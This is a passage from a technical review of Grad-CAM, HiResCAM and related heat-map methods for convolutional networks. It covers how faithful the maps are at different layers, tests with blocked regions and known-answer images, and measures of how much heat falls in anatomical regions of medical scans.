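where the double bars again mean the square root of the sum of squares. Grad-CAM fills every row of $W$ with the average row of $G$. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare this with tables that may scale one common row up or down from place to place. They prove that the best such table never has a larger error bound than Grad-CAM, and that the two are equal only when the dominant spatial pattern in the gradients is flat. A small tumour is a bad case for Grad-CAM, because the large gradients are confined to a few cells and the average spreads them over the entire scan.

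From the first layer to the last, Grad-CAM maps therefore change in reliability as well as in focus. If the heat starts on the background and ends on the object, the network may have narrowed its focus, or the early maps may have been wrong about which places mattered. The brain tumour maps show the same shift, but they came from U-Nets, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues tested classifiers.

### Maps for the most and least likely class

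Class sensitivity is how much a map changes when it is made for a different class. Rebuffi and colleagues measured it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they made one map for the class the network rated most likely and another for the class it rated least likely, then computed the rank correlation between the two maps. In one example, the most likely class was a Welsh corgi and the least likely a black widow spider. The picture contained no spider, so the second map should have been uninformative and the correlation close to zero.

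Two older methods, guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, produced almost the same map for both classes, with correlations near 1 at every layer. A contrastive version of excitation backpropagation had correlations closest to zero. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation had negative correlations, so the map for the least likely class was partly a reversed copy of the other. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned opposite relationships for the two classes.

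A negative correlation shows that a map depends on the class, but it doesn't show that the map separates two objects. In the cat and dog example, a class for which fur is counter-evidence could have an average gradient of −0.25. Its Grad-CAM map would be the exact reverse of the map for "cat", but the method would fail to separate the animals. Comparing the maps for two objects in the same picture is a stricter test.

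Rebuffi and colleagues also brought the correlations closer to zero for nearly all the methods by training the network one small step towards the class in question before computing a map. This improves the explanation, but it means examining a slightly different network.

### Methods designed for earlier layers

Researchers have developed several methods specifically to get better maps from earlier layers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted maps at several depths so that they could combine the rough location from late layers with the fine detail from early ones. LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for every position but drops negative gradients:

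$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\, A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

LayerCAM drops negative gradients, which makes its maps cleaner but discards evidence against the class. For activations of 3 and 4 with gradients of 2 and −3, LayerCAM gives 6, while summing gradient times activation gives −6. Cai warns that LayerCAM and similar methods tend to mark whatever is in the foreground, which makes them good at finding objects but unreliable as explanations. His example is a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. A good map for the class "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, should avoid both animals.

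Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, took a different approach. They argue that gradients become noisy and discontinuous as they pass back through many layers, a problem known as shattered gradients, so Grad-CAM picks the wrong channels. Relevance-CAM replaces the gradients with relevance scores. It starts with the score for the class and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to how much each unit contributed:

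$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w^+_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the response of unit $i$, $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the next layer, and $w^+_{ij}$ is the weight between them, or zero if that weight is negative. To make the result more specific to the class, Lee and colleagues give all the other classes a small negative relevance at the start. The relevance of a channel, summed over its positions, then becomes its weight in the map:

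$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} R^k_{ij}.$$

They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table gives the area shared by the hot region and the box around the object, divided by the total area the two cover. Score-CAM, which also avoids gradients, weights each channel by how the score changes when the channel's feature map masks the image.

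| Block of ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All three methods give similar results at the end of the network but differ in earlier layers. With Grad-CAM, the network appears to find the object gradually, and the overlap between heat map and object increases most in the last block. With Relevance-CAM, the overlap is nearly the same from the first block onwards.

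Relevance-CAM also gives each channel a single weight for all positions, so the averaging that Rebuffi and colleagues describe can't be the whole problem if better weights help this much. Both explanations can still be true. A channel that responds to both animals can't separate them whatever its weight, but an early layer may have other channels that can, and noisy gradients make those channels harder to identify.

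Lee and colleagues conclude that shallow layers extract class-specific information. They reason that the relevance scores only weight whole channels and can't change where the heat falls within one. Their map from the first block separated a zebra from an elephant, so some feature maps in that block must already respond differently to the two animals.

That much is right, but it doesn't mean the block has recognized a zebra. By the receptive-field formula, a cell at the end of the first block depends on a patch of the image at most 35 pixels wide. A channel for stripes would be strong on the zebra and weak on the elephant, and the relevance scores, which come from the later layers, would select it when the map is computed for the zebra class. The information that stripes mean "zebra" could lie entirely in those later layers. In another photograph, the first block's map covered both a magpie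 and the bar it was sitting on, while the third and fourth covered only the bird. Lee and colleagues suggest that shallow layers treat the two as one class and deeper layers separate them. Alternatively, the bar and the bird may just share some local features.

The advantage at early layers is smaller in VGG-16. In a second test, Lee and colleagues showed each network only the hottest half of an image's pixels and measured how much its confidence fell. With Relevance-CAM, the average drop in ResNet-50 was 39% for maps from block 2 and 22% for maps from block 4. In VGG-16 it was 72% for maps from the third pooling layer and 22% for maps from the last. They took this as a sign that VGG-16's earlier layers are less able to extract class-specific features.

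### Recovering detail from noisy early maps

If early maps contain useful information as well as noise, cleaning them up should make them useful. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* by using heat maps to outline objects. They trained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC photographs labelled only with the kinds of object present, then turned its Grad-CAM maps into outlines. From the first to the last of the network's five stages, the average overlap with the correct outlines was 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7%, 14.0% and 25.3%. Adding all five maps together gave 21.6%, less than the last map alone.

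Dong and colleagues then removed all negative gradients and the smallest 20% of positive ones before averaging. With this change, the five stages together reached an overlap of 28.3%. The benefit was larger on photographs of industrial surfaces with small defects, where the overlap rose from 25.7% for ordinary Grad-CAM to 35.4%. They conclude that shallow layers contain fine detail about the object mixed with a lot of noise.

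The shallow layers contributed only part of the gain on PASCAL VOC. Removing the negative gradients from the last stage alone raised the overlap to 26.2%, and adding the other four stages under the same rule raised it only to 26.9%. The rest of the gain came from also discarding the weak positive gradients. Dong and colleagues reported no scores for a cleaned-up shallow map on its own. Their results support using shallow layers to sharpen a late map, but not the stronger claim that a shallow map can show what information the network is using at that depth.

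More recently, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that earlier layers can sharpen a late map. Their method, *Winsor-CAM*, combines Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers and limits the influence of layers with extreme weights. On a DenseNet-121, the combined maps' overlap with the correct outlines was 46.8%, compared with 39.0% for the last layer's map. They tuned the limit separately for each image to show the method's best possible result, so a user without the correct outline should expect less overlap. By raising the limit, a user can shift the heat from the fine textures of early layers to the broader shapes of late layers without changing the network or the image.

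Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the benefit of combining layers depends on the object's size. They estimate that finer layers begin to help when the object covers fewer than about four grid cells. On a 7 by 7 grid, a tumour that takes up 3% of the image covers about one and a half cells. In their experiments, combining layers raised the pointing game score by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

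### Shapes with known answers

All these comparisons assume that a good map covers the object. To try to support this assumption, Domeniconi and colleagues made images in which they knew which pixels could matter. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape had a random colour, size, angle and position. All six classes shared the same set of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class, and the networks still classified about 99% of the test images correctly. Any heat on the background is therefore a mistake in the map.

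The position of heat within a shape is harder to judge. If a network recognizes a triangle from one corner, a map that marks only that corner is accurate but matches the full shape poorly. Domeniconi and colleagues assume that a correct map covers the whole shape, which is reasonable for ranking methods on average but less reasonable for judging a single map.

They used the images to check the measures that researchers apply when no correct map is available. One popular measure, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the heat map, which darkens the cold areas, and records how much the network's confidence falls. A small drop is supposed to mean that the map kept the important parts. But a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere only dims the picture, and the network can usually still recognize it. This meaningless map did about as well on Average Drop as real explanation methods.

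It also got a misleadingly high score on ADCC, a combined measure meant to prevent such tricks. ADCC is higher for maps that have a low Average Drop, contain little total heat, and stay similar when recomputed on the masked image. A map of 0.5 everywhere has only half the maximum heat, so its penalty is limited. Of all the measures tested, Average Drop correlated most weakly with the true quality of the maps, both on the shapes and on a second artificial dataset of birds.

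ROAD, a measure that did not give misleading scores, removes the hottest pixels first in one run and the coldest first in another, filling the gaps to blend with their surroundings. If the map is good, the classifier's confidence should fall much more in the first run. ROAD depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop with it in the combined score and called the result ARCC. ARCC tracked true quality best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on the birds.

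The weakness of Average Drop has some bearing on the Relevance-CAM results, because Lee and colleagues compared layers with a form of it. But they kept a fixed half of the pixels in every image, which rules out the trick of dimming the whole picture.

Domeniconi and colleagues used ARCC to evaluate RefineCAM, their method for cleaning up shallow maps. It enlarges the maps from a chosen layer $l$ and all the deeper layers under consideration to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

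$$L^{c}_{l,\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}.$$

A pixel stays hot only if it is hot in all of these maps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this rule raised the average ARCC score of ShapleyCAM, the method Cai proposed, from 0.42 to 0.57 with a ResNet-18, but raised LayerCAM's only from 0.52 to 0.55. Scores fell for some pairings of method and network, including Guided Grad-CAM on all four networks and ShapleyCAM on the Swin-Tiny transformer, which dropped from 0.28 to 0.09. Scores also varied widely between images, with standard deviations of around 0.3.

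RefineCAM is useful for getting a sharp map of the final answer, but a series of refined maps can't show how focus changes with depth. Each refined map is the next deeper one multiplied by values between 0 and 1, so before the final rescaling, heat can only stay the same or increase from early layers to late ones. The refined early map is also confined to places the later layers marked, so it would show a tumour even if the early layer's own map showed no sign of one.

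### A network with readable feature maps

Another option is to build a network whose feature maps need no separate explanation method. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* describes one with 24 layers. Ordinary convolutional layers can mix channels freely, so channel 5 in one layer may have nothing to do with channel 5 in the next. The feature-aligned network limits this by carrying most of each channel forward. If $X_L$ is the output of layer $L$ and $F$ stands for the layer's convolutions, then

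$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh F(X_{L-1})\Big).$$

The tanh function keeps the new part between −1 and 1, and the new part's share shrinks with depth. At the end, the network assigns each class its own small group of channels, about six in the 100-class version, and averages all the values in that group to get the class's score.

This ending explains why the last feature maps match Grad-CAM exactly. The gradient of a class score is the same constant throughout the class's own channels and zero in all the others, so the Grad-CAM map is the average of the class's channels times a constant. The design sacrifices little accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, the network was 81.8% accurate, compared with 77.7% for a ResNet-18 with the same basic training and 83.4% for one with more refined training.

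The averaged feature maps also match Grad-CAM closely in many of the later layers before the last. In a photograph of a stork, the maps for "stork" agreed well with Grad-CAM from layer 12 onwards. In a photograph of a shipping crate next to a rubbish bin, the correlation became strong only at layer 21. The paper treats such differences as a guide to how many layers the network needs to identify an object.

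The network's design accounts for part of this agreement. Values in the network lie between 0 and 1, so by the formula above, ignoring pooling, a cell can change by at most $2/L$ at layer $L$. This limit is 1 at layer 2, which is the entire range, but only one twelfth at layer 24. The last few feature maps must therefore resemble the final one, whatever the network has learned. The two kinds of map also aren't independent, because the gradients travel back through the same direct connections that carry the channels forward.

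The paper also reports a test that removed the hot pixels and measured the loss of accuracy, to see whether those pixels mattered to the answer. Both the raw feature maps and Grad-CAM did better at layer 24 than at layer 18. So even in a network built for readable feature maps, the later maps better identified the pixels that affected the answer.

In the early layers of the stork example, much of the heat lay on the grass behind the bird. This heat faded after layer 9. According to the paper, the network had enough context by then to suppress the background. But the network also pools its feature maps after layer 8, so the coarser grid may have contributed.

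## Heat maps on places the network did not use

Grad-CAM can put heat on a part of the image that has no effect on the network's answer. Suppose a layer has one channel with two cells, top and bottom. The channel's response is 2 in both cells, but the score depends only on the top one, so the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and uses that weight everywhere, which gives a heat of 1 in both cells. Multiplying the response by the gradient at each position instead gives 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom.

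The correct map is obvious here, but with most trained networks nobody knows in advance which places the network used. Two studies avoided this problem in different ways. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, studied networks whose last step is simple enough to calculate what each place contributed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network that had no access to part of the image.

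### HiResCAM and its proof

HiResCAM, the method Draelos and Carin proposed, has the same formula as gradient times activation, applied to a convolutional layer. They proved that it is faithful at the last convolutional layer if only one fully connected layer follows. A fully connected layer computes each score as a weighted sum of all its inputs, so every cell of every channel has its own weight:

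$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}.$$

The gradient of the score with respect to a response is therefore that response's weight, so the HiResCAM heat at a position is $\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, which is exactly what the position adds to the score. Setting every channel to zero at that position would lower the score by the same amount. Grad-CAM instead replaces all the weights of a channel with their average, which the network does not use in its calculation.

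In standard ResNets and DenseNets, which average each feature map just before the fully connected layer, the two methods give identical maps. Neither method has a guarantee in networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. They measured the distance between each map and the true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the kind of object. HiResCAM's was zero, which follows from the proof.

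Grad-CAM's less accurate maps often looked better than HiResCAM's. With the ResNet, Grad-CAM's overlap with the correct outlines was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marked only a potted plant, although the network had also used other parts of the scene. A method can score well on overlap with objects because its maps leave out background that the network used.

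HiResCAM does better in tests that change the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues started with an empty image, revealed the hottest pixels first, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence rose. On 180 PASCAL VOC photographs, HiResCAM scored 0.854 and their own newer method scored 0.848, a difference that was not statistically significant. The newer method did significantly better than all the other methods they tried.

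### Heat on the wrong organ

In medical images, a misplaced hot spot can suggest that a network relied on irrelevant anatomy. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, examined this with AxialNet, a network they built to detect 80 kinds of abnormality. They used RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 36,316 chest scans whose labels list the abnormalities in each scan but don't outline them.

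AxialNet treats a scan as a stack of horizontal slices. The same convolutional layers process every slice, and one fully connected layer gives each slice a score for each abnormality. The network then averages the slice scores. If $z_h$ stands for the responses to slice $h$, and there are $H$ slices, the score for the whole scan is

$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w^c \cdot z_h.$$

This is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by $H$, so the proof still applies. HiResCAM heat at a position in a slice is that position's contribution to the score for the whole scan.

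Draelos and Carin then made both maps for the same network, scan and abnormality. In their examples of three lung findings (hazy patches called ground-glass opacity, general lung opacity and aspiration), Grad-CAM marked the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map would mistakenly conclude that the network had used the wrong organ. In other examples, including honeycombing (a pattern of lung scarring), both maps were plausible. Draelos and Carin chose the examples to illustrate the problem and did not report how often it occurs.

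They suspect that the three lung findings activate channels for light grey tissue. The heart is a lighter grey than the lung next to it, so these channels also respond strongly there. If the fully connected layer uses such a channel in the lungs but gives it little weight over the heart, Grad-CAM will still put heat on the heart because it applies a single weight to the whole channel, as in the two-cell example.

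### How much heat lay in the right organ

To measure this across many scans, Draelos and Carin introduced a score called OrganIoU. It is a region share, the fraction of a map's heat that falls inside a chosen region, in this case the organs where the abnormality appears. They counted only heat above a threshold chosen separately for each abnormality. A map whose only heat is a small spot anywhere in the correct lung would score 100%, so the score doesn't test whether the map covers the abnormality.

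Software extracted each abnormality's location from the radiology report, and simple image processing automatically outlined the lungs and the area between them. Draelos and Carin had no hand-drawn outlines to check these against. The outlining missed one or both lungs in 4% of scans, and for those they used rough divisions of the scan instead.

They trained one version of AxialNet in the ordinary way. In another, they added a penalty for HiResCAM heat outside the permitted organs.

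| Training of AxialNet | Grad-CAM, heat in permitted organs (%) | HiResCAM, heat in permitted organs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| With penalty | 21.4 | 27.6 |

After ordinary training, the two averages were almost the same even though individual maps could point to different organs, so an average region share can hide large errors in single maps. Both averages were also low. The low HiResCAM average is a finding about AxialNet itself, because a HiResCAM map shows what each position contributed. Most of the strong evidence came from outside the permitted organs.

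With the penalty, the HiResCAM figure rose by a third, partly because the training directly optimized HiResCAM maps. But in AxialNet those maps equal the contributions, so the network really had shifted its evidence towards the permitted organs. Grad-CAM showed little of this change. The shift also made AxialNet slightly worse at detecting abnormalities. Its median AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate scans with and without an abnormality (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), fell from 70.9 to 68.2.

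A higher region share doesn't show that one method is more faithful than another. In smaller runs with 2,000 training scans, HiResCAM usually had the higher share, but Grad-CAM had 15.1% to HiResCAM's 14.1% when the network started from random weights instead of weights learned on ImageNet. If a network relies on the wrong organs, a faithful map should have a low share. Draelos and Carin therefore argue that overlap can't be used to judge a map, but can be used to judge a network if the map is already known to be faithful.

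Heat in the wrong place can help reveal a shortcut the network has learned. For atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, AxialNet's HiResCAM maps after ordinary training marked fat in the body wall instead of the artery. Excess weight is a risk factor for the disease, so the network may have learned to use fat as a shortcut. It gave an overweight patient a probability 170% above average, but a thinner patient with clear signs of the disease only 108% above average. With the penalty, the thinner patient's score rose to 157% above average and more of the heat fell on the artery.

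### A classifier with part of its view blocked

The CT comparison relies on a proof about what the network used. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead prevented a network from using the bottom of an image. They removed the final pooling step from VGG-16, which left 14-by-14 feature maps at the last convolutional layer. Throughout training, they held all weights from the bottom nine rows to the next layer at zero, so only the top five rows could affect the answer.

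The lowest of these five rows is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image. Its receptive field is 196 pixels across, so it extends 98 pixels below that centre, to about pixel 170. The 54 rows of pixels below that, 24% of the image, couldn't affect any score.

The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The correct class was among its top five choices in 87.0% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. Its first choice was correct in 66.5% of cases, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet objects tend to be centred.

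They then made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. Every image had two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the blocked zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to produce pictures of one animal stacked on another. Using the same kind of animal twice makes the test demanding, because a channel that responds to the top animal will probably respond to the bottom one too.

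The table gives the heat strength in the blocked zone as a percentage of the heat strength in the whole map. Strength is the square root of the sum of the squared heat values, so these percentages aren't region shares. A map with uniform heat would score 49, and a map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared heat in the blocked zone.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
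| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All the methods except HiResCAM put heat in the blocked zone. They calculate their weights differently, but each gives a channel the same weight at every position. Ablation-CAM, for example, uses no gradients and instead sets a whole channel to zero and measures how much the score falls. In the two-cell example, the score would fall from 2 to 0, so Ablation-CAM would correctly identify the channel as important but still mark the top and bottom equally. A better estimate of a channel's importance doesn't solve this problem if the network uses the channel in only one place.

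Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can make this mistake in an untrained network. Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer of more than 20 filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling and one fully connected layer that has no access to the bottom half of the feature maps. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent random numbers from the same bell curve, centred on zero. Averaged over many such networks, the Grad-CAM heat at any position, including those in the blocked half, is greater than zero unless the patch of image beneath it is completely black.

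This happens because random weights are as likely to count for the answer as against it, so before the final ReLU the heat at a position is positive half the time and negative half the time. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. In the proof, the expected heat depends on the patch of image but not on whether the network can use it. The theorem covers only the average for a shallow, untrained network, so it doesn't predict where heat will fall in a particular trained network. But the problem can remain after training, as it does in the VGG network.

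### An apparent move from one organ to another

The same error can make heat appear to move between layers. Suppose an early layer has a channel for light grey tissue, which responds with 4 at the heart and 2 at a hazy patch of lung. A later layer has a channel that responds only to the lung. In both layers, the score depends on the lung, not the heart.

| Layer | Place | Response | Gradient | Grad-CAM heat | HiResCAM heat |
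|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Heart | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Early | Lung | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Late | Heart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | Lung | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Grad-CAM heat is strongest at the heart in the early layer and at the lung in the late one, but the heart had no effect on the score at either layer. The shift is therefore not evidence that the network used the heart first and the lung later. The heat moved because the channels' selectivity changed between the layers, and selectivity determines how much the averaging distorts the map.

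In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs in a square and passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of real networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They connected each class score to only one photograph, so that score could not use the other three. The top-left and bottom-right photographs showed the same class. For the score connected to the top-left photograph, heat on any of the others is a mistake, whichever layer the map comes from.

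Gradient times activation put nearly all its heat on the correct photograph at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. The small errors came from enlarging the maps. Grad-CAM did poorly at the input and improved towards the last layer, where it still marked both photographs of the same class. The other photographs could not affect the score at any layer, so it would be wrong to read Grad-CAM's maps as a record of the network gradually narrowing its focus to the right part of the image.

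Leaving out the averaging removes one kind of error but does not make early maps clear. In another test, Rao and colleagues passed the whole square through the network at once, so all four photographs could affect each score. Gradient times activation, which does no averaging, was still noisy at the input and improved with depth. Grad-CAM at the input marked edges in all four photographs, whatever their class.

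Relevance scores can also highlight places the network did not use. Rao and colleagues showed this by adding a layer to one of their disconnected networks. Two units in that layer carried signals from the unused photographs that cancelled each other out, so the network's output scores did not change. But when they passed relevance back only through positive contributions, nearly all of it went to the unused photographs. Relevance-CAM uses the same rule.

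Researchers who see heat move from one organ to another can at least repeat the maps with HiResCAM at the same layers. Grad-CAM's averaging is the likely cause if the movement disappears, but not the whole explanation if it remains. Draelos and Carin warned that the maps in a published tuberculosis study might be misleading, partly because the study had applied Grad-CAM at different layers. The study's network ended in an averaging step and one fully connected layer, so a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer would have been faithful.

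### What HiResCAM leaves open

The proof for HiResCAM does not extend to earlier layers, but part of the guarantee holds at any depth. If a cell can't affect the score, its gradient is zero, so its heat is also zero. This is why HiResCAM scored 0.0 on the blocked VGG network, even though that network's three fully connected layers put it outside the proof.

The reverse is not true, because a cell can have zero heat and still matter. Suppose the later layers turn a response $x$ into the score

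$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The score rises with the response $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. If $x$ is 2, a tiny change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the heat are both zero, but removing the response would lower the score from 1 to 0. This mismatch can't happen when only one fully connected layer follows, since the score then changes at a constant rate. At an early layer followed by many ReLUs, a region that is cold on a HiResCAM map may still be necessary for the answer.

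Even at the last layer, the guarantee applies to cells of the feature map, not to the pixels beneath them. In the blocked VGG network, HiResCAM left the bottom 136 rows (61% of the image) without heat, although the network was unable to use only the bottom 54. It could use the 82 rows in between because the cells above them have large receptive fields. AxialNet's receptive fields at the last convolutional layer are 691 pixels wide, while a slice is 420, so heat over a lung may partly reflect the heart or body wall.

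Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested which pixels individual cells depend on by changing an image step by step to bring one cell's response towards zero and recording which pixels had changed. In a ResNet-101 shown a photograph of a bear, some cells of the last feature map depended mainly on a small part, such as the head or an ear, while others drew on much of the body and the background. In two deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row drew on the middle of the face, so enlarging the map to fit the image would put their heat in the wrong place. These results come from a few example images, but they show that a cell's position can be a poor guide to where its information comes from.

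A position can also be hot on a HiResCAM map without helping the network choose between classes. If it adds 3 to the scores for two tumour types, for example, it is hot on both maps but doesn't favour either type over the other. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that depends only on the differences between scores. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, proved that adding the same map to the HiResCAM map of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They recommend subtracting one class's map from another's to show what favoured the first. AxialNet avoids this problem because it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each abnormality.

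The colours can also mislead, because HiResCAM maps usually go through a final ReLU and rescaling that make the hottest position bright red even when the network correctly predicts no abnormality. A map also doesn't show what the network detected at a hot position. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognizes pneumonia from image-compression artefacts inside the lungs. The heat would be in the right organ, so a doctor couldn't notice the mistake from the map.

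## Measuring how focus moves between anatomical regions

Researchers can check the descriptive half of the staged reading by measuring how much heat falls in each anatomical region at each layer. Most of the brain tumour studies instead compared example maps by eye. To measure a movement, researchers need an outline of each region, a shared grid for the maps and outlines, a rule for negative values, and a way to compare layers. Any of these choices can create an apparent movement or hide a real one, so researchers should settle them before looking at the maps.

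### Outlining the regions

The most direct approach is to outline each region on the patient's own scan, by hand or with software. A tumour has to be outlined this way because its location varies between patients. For normal anatomy, researchers can instead register the scans, which means shifting and stretching each one until it lines up with a template. They apply the same transformation to the heat map and then use an atlas, a set of outlines drawn once on the template.

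Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptAD*, did this for a network that grades Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. They registered every scan to a standard brain template and took their regions from the Harvard-Oxford atlas. In one of their two datasets, they compared the outline of each registered brain with that of the template and found a median Dice score of 0.993. That is a very close match, but only for the brain's outer edge, and a small structure inside could still be out of place. They also note that the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, are smaller in the atlas than in many older people. Some heat on a patient's ventricles therefore counts towards the tissue beside them.

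Yang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, used a simpler registration for chest X-rays. Software drew a box around each person's lungs, and the researchers aligned the images by the corners of the box. They then averaged the Grad-CAM maps within five-year age groups. In people in their twenties, the heat lay on areas such as the first rib and the spine in the neck. After 40, it appeared at the heart and the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery. The researchers identified these regions by eye. Matching the corners of a box doesn't align the ribs or heart inside it, so small structures blur together in the average.

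An average map can also show a pattern that appears in no patient's map. If half the maps show heat only on the left lung and half only on the right, the average shows heat on both. Measuring each patient's map before averaging keeps this variation visible.

Some studies use even rougher regions. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) applies one fixed area to every X-ray, leaving out the image borders and everything below the diaphragm. The share of heat in this area is its "Lung Attention Ratio". But this area presumably includes the heart and spine too, so a high ratio doesn't show that the heat was on the lungs.

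### Region share and enrichment

Negative values make regional shares meaningless, so they need to be handled first. If the heart has a total of 5 and the rest of the image a total of −4, the heart's share is 500%. Grad-CAM already sets negative values to zero, but gradient times activation can leave them in the map. Setting negative cells to zero keeps only the evidence for an answer, while taking absolute values also keeps the evidence against it. Yang and colleagues chose absolute values because a feature that lowers an age estimate matters as much as one that raises it.

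The two rules can give different results. A region with one cell at 5 and another at −5 has a heat of 5 under the first rule and 10 under the second. Researchers should use the same rule at every layer and apply it before enlarging the map, because interpolating between positive and negative cells cancels some of both. Removing the negative cells will leave some maps blank. These maps have no region share, so a study should report how many there were.

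Write $H^l_i$ for the heat at position $i$ on the map for layer $l$, with no negative values left. If $R$ is a region, $\Omega$ is the whole area under study, and $|R|$ and $|\Omega|$ are their sizes, the region share $s$ and the enrichment $e$ are

$$s_l(R) = \frac{\sum_{i\in R} H^l_i}{\sum_{i\in\Omega} H^l_i}, \qquad e_l(R) = \frac{s_l(R)}{|R|/|\Omega|}.$$

An enrichment of 1 means the region's share of the heat equals its share of the area. Enrichment also equals the average heat in the region divided by the average heat over the whole area.

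A region's share of the heat can grow simply because heat elsewhere has faded, since shares always add up to 100%. Suppose the heart covers 20% of an image and holds 22% of the heat at one layer and 50% at a later layer. Its enrichment rises from 1.1 to 2.5, so focus appears to shift towards the heart. If the early map has 22 units of heat on the heart and 78 elsewhere, and the later map has 22 in both places, the heat on the heart has not changed. If the later map instead has 78 units in both places, the heat on the heart has more than tripled, but the enrichment is the same.

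The result also depends on which part of the image is counted. Suppose the body fills 60% of the image and no heat falls outside it. The heart covers a third of the body, so its enrichment measured within the body rises from 0.66 to 1.5. It therefore starts with less than its expected share, whereas measured over the whole image it starts with slightly more. In a brain scan with a black background, even uniform heat over the brain would give every brain region an enrichment above 1 if the background were counted. Lepcha and colleagues avoided this by counting only the parts of the brain that their network received.

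A region's maximum enrichment depends on its size. The heart's enrichment in this example can't exceed 5, while the enrichment of a tumour that covers 2% of the image can reach 50. An enrichment of 4 would mean 80% of all the heat for the heart but only 8% for the tumour. Comparing one region across layers is therefore safer than comparing two regions of different sizes.

Published studies use several variations on these measures, each with a weakness. *MalariAI* (2026), which describes a system for classifying malaria parasites in blood samples, subtracts the area fraction from the region share instead of dividing by it. The heart's score would go from 2 to 30 percentage points. Subtracting prevents a little heat on a tiny region from producing a very high score, but a large region can outscore a tiny one even when the large region's relative excess is much smaller. For example, a tumour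 covering 2% of the image scores 6 points when it has four times its expected heat, while a region covering half the image scores 10 points with only 1.2 times its expected heat.

*SAIL* (2026), a study of retinal scans, gives a formula that divides the heat in each retinal layer by the total for all the retinal layers. The formula leaves out heat outside the retina, so the layers' shares would add up to 100% even if 90% of the heat were elsewhere. It also doesn't adjust for thickness, so a thick layer gets a larger share than a thin one even when the heat is uniform.

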